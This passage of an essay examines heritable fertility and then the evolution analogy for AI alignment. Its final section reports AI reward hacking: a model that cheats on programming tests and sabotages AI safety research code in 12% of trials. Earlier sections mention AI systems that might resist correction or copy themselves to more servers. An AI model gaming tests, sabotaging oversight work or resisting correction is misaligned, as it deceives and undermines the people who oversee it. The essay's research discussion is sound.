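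A simpler check is to compare people's family sizes with their parents'. Under the model's assumptions, someone whose parents had one child more than average should have 0.3 more than average. Murphy (2013), in *Cross-National Patterns of Intergenerational Continuities in Childbearing in Developed Countries*, reports that the correlations in earlier British and American surveys were mostly between 0.15 and 0.20. These correlations include what parents pass on by example as well as by genes. If family sizes vary about as much in both generations and again follow a Poisson distribution, such correlations imply a gain of 0.15 to 0.20 children per generation. Fertility would then take three or four generations to rise from 1.5 to 2.1, instead of two.

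The resemblance between parents' and children's family sizes grew during the demographic transition. Among English women between the sixteenth and nineteenth centuries, the correlation between mothers' and daughters' family sizes was just 0.02. Murphy's own data, from 28 developed countries, show positive correlations into the most recent period but no further increase. In France, according to *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?*, the link was only half as strong for women born in the 1960s as for women born in the late 1920s, after adjustment for social and economic circumstances.

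Vogl (2020), in *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, measured how much this process changes average fertility, using surveys of 966,498 women in 40 developing countries. Vogl's formula has the same form as the breeder's equation, with the observed link between mothers' and daughters' fertility in place of heritability:

$$\Delta = \beta\,\frac{V}{m}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the number of extra children a woman has for each extra child her mother had, and $\Delta$ is how much unequal family sizes in the mothers' generation raise the daughters' average family size.

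Where the total fertility rate had fallen below 3, this effect raised it by 4% on average. At a rate of 2.5, that is 0.1 children per woman, a third of what Collins and Page add per generation. The comparison is rough because most of these countries were still in transition and the link between generations was getting stronger. Even so, real populations do show a small upward push of the kind Collins and Page describe.

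Vogl also found that women from large families sometimes have fewer children than women from small ones. Before fertility falls, better-off and better-educated parents tend to have more children, and those children get more schooling. When the decline starts, educated people reduce their fertility first, so children from the largest families may go on to have the smallest. Among older cohorts in parts of Africa, a woman with ten siblings could expect a third of a child fewer than a woman with none. Among recent cohorts in the Andes, where large families had come to have less schooling, such a woman could expect one more child. Any heritable trait that helped people stay in school would have been associated with large families in one generation and small families in the next.

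### A race between selection and new ways of living

The biggest assumption in the projections is that nothing new will push fertility down. Collins and Page acknowledge that the past looks more like a series of such changes, including women's entry into paid work, rising incomes and better contraception. They still expect population growth because these changes have largely run their course in rich countries, where people already control their fertility almost completely, few children die, and nearly as many women work as men. Any new pressure would have to work differently from those that people with large families have already resisted.

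Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, modelled what happens when new pressures do keep arriving. People in their model get preferences from their parents and pick up lifestyles from the people around them. At first everyone has a large family, even those who would prefer a different life, because they have nobody living that life to copy. When a low-fertility lifestyle appears, it spreads quickly among the people it suits, and fertility falls. But the people it does not suit keep having large families and passing on their preferences, so people like them make up a larger share of each new generation and fertility recovers.

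A second version has many lifestyles, and children's preferences can differ from their parents'. Fertility again falls and then rises, but not to its old level, as the Royal Society's *A fertile future?* explains. If new lifestyles arrive fast enough, fertility may stay low indefinitely. People who resisted one alternative to family life may give in to the next, so selection for resisting the first does little to raise fertility.

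On Collins and Page's figures, selection adds 0.3 children per generation, or 0.01 a year, so a succession of new lifestyles that lowered fertility by only 0.01 a year would cancel it. The model is very simple, with generations that never overlap and no governments, mass media or limits on resources, so it cannot be used to predict how fast new lifestyles will come. It does show that fertility can stay low even while selection favours large families.

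People sometimes make the case for a recovery by pointing to high-fertility religious groups such as the Amish, who will supposedly outgrow everyone else. That depends on how many of their children stay. Suppose a group has enough children to multiply by 1.4 each generation, which is close to three per woman, but only 70% of those children keep the group's way of life. If nobody joins from outside, the group changes by a factor of

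$$1.4 \times 0.7 = 0.98$$

each generation. It shrinks, even though every generation of parents more than replaces itself. If the group kept 90% of its children, the factor would be 1.26 and it would grow tenfold in ten generations. In both cases a survey would find that people from large families tend to have more children, so a positive correlation between generations is no guarantee of growth.

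This is a better argument against religious communities coming to dominate than against genetic selection. Someone who leaves the Amish and gives up their norms still has the same genes, and may still have more children than their new neighbours. But selection can reverse the decline only if the highest-fertility groups stay above replacement. It can only favour family sizes that people actually have, and if even those groups averaged 1.9 children, a population made up entirely of such people would still decline.

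The economist Robin Hanson doubts that selection will raise fertility soon. In *How Long Will Population Fall?*, on Overcoming Bias, he finds it suspicious that selection is supposedly about to start working now, when it did not visibly reverse the long declines of the Greek and Roman empires or the fertility decline of the last few centuries. One of the 2019 paper's two authors replied that this was a fair question. They had meant that forecasters should count heritability as a force against the decline, and that anyone who expects culture to keep fertility down has to explain how it can keep outweighing an effect that accumulates.

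The ancient examples are weak evidence, since fertility may barely have been heritable in populations without modern birth control. The recent ones are harder to dismiss, because fertility was already strongly heritable among some Danish women born over a century ago, so selection has had several generations to work in at least one rich country. As for the reply, Kolk and colleagues had already described how culture could keep fertility low despite selection if it kept changing.

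### The forecast so far

Collins and Page projected that the world fertility rate would fall from 2.52 in 2010–2015 to 2.21 by the end of the century. It has already fallen to about 2.25. The UN's 2024 revision projects a population of 10.2 billion in 2100, 700 million fewer than the UN expected a decade earlier, according to Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century* (2024). The 2024 projection is 1.1 billion below the UN-based projection that Collins and Page thought too low, and 2.2 billion below their own. The UN now gives an 80% probability that world population will peak this century, up from about 30% ten years before.

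The demographic economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect an even earlier peak, at about 9 billion people around 2056, according to IntelliNews. They modelled fertility in 236 countries and territories since 1950 and found a country-specific downward trend in 219 of them, with none levelling off. Most of the fall has come outside the rich countries, and among women with less money and schooling, according to their summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026). Those are largely the people whose higher fertility was expected to raise the average again.

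Collins and Page's projection for 2100 is 2.2 billion above the UN's latest, but only half of that gap comes from their own equation. The other half was already in the UN-based projection they started from, so it says nothing about heritability. Rich countries are a better test than the world total, because the equation has fertility there rising already. Instead it has fallen to record lows, as Kearney and Levine (2026) report in *Is Low Fertility in High-Income Countries Here to Stay?*

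For several decades, the United States had around 65 to 71 births a year per 1,000 women of childbearing age. The rate began to fall in about 2007 and reached 54.6 in 2023 (Kearney and Pardue, 2026), a drop of at least 16%. Over those sixteen years, selection at Collins and Page's rate would have added about 0.16 of a child, or 8% on a base of two. Selection may have reduced the fall, but other pressures clearly outweighed it.

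Annual birth rates can mislead, because they dip when women merely postpone having children. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, therefore looked at how many children each generation of women ended up having. Where that number has fallen low, it has not rebounded. They conclude that low fertility will probably persist for a long time, though they stress that future birth rates are uncertain. A later recovery remains possible, because selection keeps favoring higher fertility as long as differences in fertility are heritable. The recovery would become visible only once other pressures were lowering fertility by less than a few tenths of a child per generation, and they have recently been lowering it by much more.

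## What falling fertility can show about the goals of AI systems

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, often use human evolution to illustrate the danger. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares writes that our ape ancestors ate because they were hungry and had sex because it felt good. These motives led to descendants without the apes having to think about them. Humans can think about descendants, but they still eat and have sex from the old motives rather than for the sake of fitness, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without having children.

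Soares expects something similar from AI. Developers reward a system for behaviour they like, and the system may acquire motives that only coincided with that behaviour in training. As it becomes more capable, its skills should carry over to new situations better than its good behaviour does. Very different tasks all reward accurate reasoning, so training on any of them pushes a system towards it, but nothing comparable pushes the system's goals towards the intended ones. The "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for the point when a system's abilities suddenly improve and it stops behaving well.

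The analogy is central to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to a hostile reply, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), the book argues that nobody watching our distant ancestors could easily have foreseen a taste for ice cream, and that a mature AI's preferences should be just as hard to predict and very unlikely to match ours. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* similarly says that nobody can predict a person's behaviour from their DNA, and that engineers know even less about how a model's billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, produce its behaviour.

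In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares makes two claims. The weaker one is that people regularly trade fitness off against other things. For example, you would probably refuse an offer to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with calculations that served your fitness better. The stronger one is that if an AI valued goodness only in the way that people value fitness, the future would not be particularly good. Soares accepts that the second claim is more controversial.

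The thought experiment about scenery is about motives, and people would presumably give the same answer even if they all had ten children. Falling fertility is the part of the analogy that concerns results. If it is a real failure, it shows that the wrong motives can eventually affect results.

### Did selection fail?

Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, thinks that selection succeeded spectacularly. By Cannell's estimate, humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical great ape species at copying their genes. If intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, we might also expect to find the ruins of clever species that had died out, and we don't. (Cannell concedes that we could not have observed our own extinction.)

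Some commenters on the post reply that this is the wrong measure, because selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not the total grows. One imagines a gene that gives its carriers slightly more offspring than their neighbours, but lowers everybody's fertility a little with each copy. The gene would spread even if it drove the species extinct. Cannell answers that competition between groups and species works against such genes, though the critic thinks this is a much weaker force.

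The critics count it as a failure that people leave far fewer copies of their genes than they could. Both sides can be right about the facts. If every couple in a population raised four children but could raise eight, the population would double each generation, which is a success on Cannell's measure and a failure on the critics'. The Uppsala results are evidence of failure only on the critics' measure.

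Total population is also a poor guide to people's motives, because falling death rates can keep it growing while couples are already choosing to have fewer children. If births keep falling, the population will eventually shrink, although it would have to shrink enormously before there were fewer humans than other apes.

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026) defends human motives differently, arguing that a stronger drive to reproduce might have left fewer people alive today, because our other interests led to the industrial civilisation that made the population explosion possible. A commenter objects that nobody could measure such an effect, whereas births are easy to count. Measured by births, people do much better than chance but much worse than the optimum, and the commenter thinks whether to call this "misaligned" is a matter of interpretation.

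Cannell's measure shows how things have turned out so far, while the critics' shows what happens when the target conflicts with the system's own motives. I expect the critics' measure to be the better guide to how an AI system will behave in a new environment, since conflicts that were once rare may become common there. But only Cannell's can rule out the claim that a mismatch of motives must quickly end in disaster.

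Evolution may also have had no fixed goal for people to depart from. Dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, cites Kaj Sotala as holding roughly this view. Selection favoured dark moths when soot blackened English trees, and pale ones when the air cleared. Both changes raised fitness, but only because fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait. On this view, selection gave people a mixture of desires, including for sex, children and much else, and people still pursue that mixture. Foragers limited their families long before modern contraception, sometimes by infanticide. If so, an AI trained on one constant goal might stay closer to that goal than people have stayed to fitness.

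Dynomight disagrees about the target, arguing that a trait spreads only if it helps its carriers reproduce. The moths' colours changed, but whichever colour spread did so because it helped moths reproduce. This seems right, and it is all the weak version of the analogy needs. A motive can become common because of its effects and persist after those effects have gone. Sotala's point is a stronger objection to the idea that human motives have changed beyond recognition.

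Dynomight rates how strongly modern people still pursue seven goals that plausibly aided reproduction in the past. Status gets 10 out of 10, avoiding hunger and cold 9.5, parenting 7 and friendship 6, and all seven average 8.2. The numbers are made up, but the pattern is plausible. In *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, Eli Tyre also finds it encouraging that the drive for status has survived such large changes in how people live.

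This is only partly good news. Vining and Kaplan blame the desire for status for pulling people away from large families, and it could do that because it survived so well. Dynomight also thinks the failure lies mainly in the link between these goals and fitness. One Dutch sperm donor may have 1,000 biological children, yet few men feel any urge to copy him, because donating sperm satisfies none of the usual desires. A developer who reliably instilled a simple goal in an AI would still have to make sure that pursuing it kept leading to the intended result.

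### Selecting genomes and adjusting networks

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, objects that selection and AI training change different things. Selection changes genomes, which set up a brain and its rules for learning. The brain then learns for a lifetime, and what it has learned is lost when the person dies unless other people have picked it up. Even at two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while selection makes one small adjustment per generation. AI developers mostly use gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's own weights to reduce its errors.

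Pope thinks this explains why human capabilities grew so suddenly. Once culture let each generation keep some of what the last had learned, knowledge accumulated thousands of times faster than genes changed. AI training doesn't discard learning on a comparable scale, so Pope sees no reason to expect the same kind of jump.

The difference also affects what low fertility can show about AI goals. In goal misgeneralization, one system learns in one environment and then acts in another. Modern people's brains learned in the modern world from the start, so Pope regards ancestral and modern humans as two separate training runs.

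That describes differences between distant generations better than it describes adults who change their behavior. In the Albuquerque data, couples with two children became much less likely to have a third after 1962, only a few years after the height of the baby boom. Many of them must have grown up in much the same world as the people who had children during the boom. Pope could reply that people never stop learning, so these adults were still in training. If so, human history contains few clear examples of a system that finished training and then met a new environment, whereas developers can release an AI with its weights fixed.

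Barnett and colleagues, of the AI company Mechanize, make a similar objection to the book. They argue that the genome holds very little information compared with the brain, so natural selection has only coarse control over what people want. They think gradient descent is more like human learning than natural selection is, and that in human learning you do get what you train for. For example, someone who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

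The demographic transition is a difficult case for this claim. In Matlab, Bangladesh, fertility fell by more than half in under fifty years, so many of the women having small families by the end must have grown up among large ones. They also learned from schools, neighbours and their own circumstances, so Barnett and colleagues could reply that everything the women learned, taken together, still predicts small families. But a developer would then need to know everything a model has learned, which is hard when it has learned from much of the internet.

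Direct access to the weights also doesn't settle which goal a system will learn. A commenter on *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues, without mentioning evolution, that training a large network until it makes few errors doesn't show how it avoids them, so its behaviour in unfamiliar conditions remains uncertain. Pope's objection greatly weakens evolution as evidence for how often this problem occurs, but it doesn't resolve the commenter's worry.

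*selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes that gradient descent resembles selective breeding more than natural selection. A breeder chooses a trait and keeps selecting for it. The breeder can also inspect each generation before breeding the next, which doesn't happen in natural selection.

### What each cause of low fertility would mean

These writers argue more about whether humans failed than about why fertility fell. The anthropological explanations for the fall would support quite different lessons. Most of the comparisons with AI below are inferences from those explanations that neither the anthropologists nor the AI writers make.

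Condoms are a poor starting point for explaining the fall in fertility. Fertility was falling across most of Europe decades before the pill, and among the Maya women whom Kramer and colleagues followed, families were starting to shrink before sterilisation contributed much. Better contraception makes it easier for couples to have a very small family, but they must first want one.

The timing also fits badly with a sharp left turn. People could talk, plan and make complicated tools for tens of thousands of years before fertility fell. Soares could reply that their motives had already diverged from fitness and that they lacked only the opportunity to act on them. That is reasonable, but it makes the change in circumstances more important than the leap in ability.

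If the adaptive account were true, low fertility would not be a failure. Having fewer children would lead to more descendants in later generations, much as a chess program sacrifices a piece to gain an advantage later. The Albuquerque and Uppsala studies found no such gain in descendants, so the adaptive account looks unlikely.

Kaplan's theory fits goal misgeneralization best. Langosco and colleagues (2022) showed the same pattern in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game, with the coin always at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, still dodging obstacles skilfully. It had learned to go right, which in training had always led to the coin.

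Kaplan's account makes low fertility resemble the CoinRun experiment, in which an agent trained on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end kept running there after the coin was moved. On this account, people pursue wealth and standing, which used to lead to more descendants. Modern parents are at least as good as foragers at providing for their families, but this no longer leads to more births. The motive and the competence are still there but are no longer linked to fitness. The comparison depends on Kaplan's theory, however, which only partly explains the strength of the motive.

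The kin influence hypothesis suggests a different danger. According to the hypothesis, people acquire a new norm because they learn less from relatives and more from colleagues and teachers. This is more like retraining a model on somebody else's data than releasing it with a fixed goal. If AI systems learned in a similar way, their developers would have to worry about who supplied the later training, even if the first round had gone well.

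Pope and Dynomight both raise this concern. Pope thinks that AI systems that keep refining their own training data are riskier than those that only help with research, because strange feedback loops could draw them away from human values. Dynomight imagines AI systems talking to each other on forums, where the ideas that spread best would be ones like copying yourself to more servers. Boyd and Richerson describe small-family norms spreading among people in much the same way. There is fairly good evidence that people learn from neighbours, but only weak evidence that losing touch with kin lowers fertility, so the general lesson about social learning is safer than the specific one about kin.

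A heritable rebound in fertility would be a correction by continued selection. Cannell relies on this as a last line of defence, arguing that if too many people stopped reproducing, genes that make people consciously want descendants would become more common. Over generations, selection would replace people who wanted two children with the descendants of those who wanted more, without changing anyone's mind. The equivalent in AI is to withdraw a model that pursues the wrong goal and train another, rather than to reform the first.

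This kind of correction has to be faster than the changes that cause the problem. In rich countries, selection has so far been too slow. AI developers can replace a model in months, so they can correct faults much faster, provided they notice them and can still act. Barnett and colleagues expect that developers will be able to act, because AI systems should pass through many stages at which they are strong enough to cause problems but too weak to take over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a system powerful enough to kill everyone would also be able to resist correction, so the methods must work the first time they are used on such a system. The history of fertility can't settle this disagreement, because people with small families can't stop selection from favouring other people's genes.

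### Evidence from AI systems themselves

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that the comparison with evolution is no longer useful because better evidence is now available. The fact that most wars kill fewer than a million people helps to forecast the toll of a war that has not begun, but it is nearly worthless for a war already under way, when there are reports from the war itself. Similarly, the post says that a broad analogy with evolution may have been part of a reasonable guess about AI in 2005. Researchers can now train AI systems and watch how they behave in unfamiliar situations, and even poor evidence of that kind is better than the analogy. The post accepts only that evolution shows such a failure is possible.

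Both sides already appeal to such evidence. Barnett and colleagues point out that millions of people use AI systems every day in situations absent from the training data, and rarely if ever catch one plotting to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly talk reveals little about a system trained repeatedly to talk that way. They instead list troubling cases, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet's regular cheating on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues call these behaviours rare and recognisably human. Perhaps they are, but a motive can be recognisably human and still not be the one developers intended.

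MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested how such cheating generalises, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They taught a language model about ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program report success without solving the problem. Then they trained it on real coding tasks where those tricks earned a reward. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

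They next gave the model standard safety training, using prompts that resembled ordinary chat. It then behaved well in chat but still misbehaved on tasks where it had to act on its own. This resembles the pattern Soares fears, in which good behaviour holds in situations like those in training but fails elsewhere. This case is less clear than CoinRun because the experiment did not identify a single goal that the model pursued throughout.

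The 12% is not an estimate for ordinary models, since the researchers supplied the tricks and chose tasks that were vulnerable to them. More varied safety training helped, and so did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The latter removed most of the wider misbehaviour, even though the model went on cheating. The same rewards therefore led to different behaviour elsewhere, depending on how the researchers had described the task. That counts against Barnett and colleagues' confidence that you get what you train for, but it also means developers can adjust the description and test the effect.
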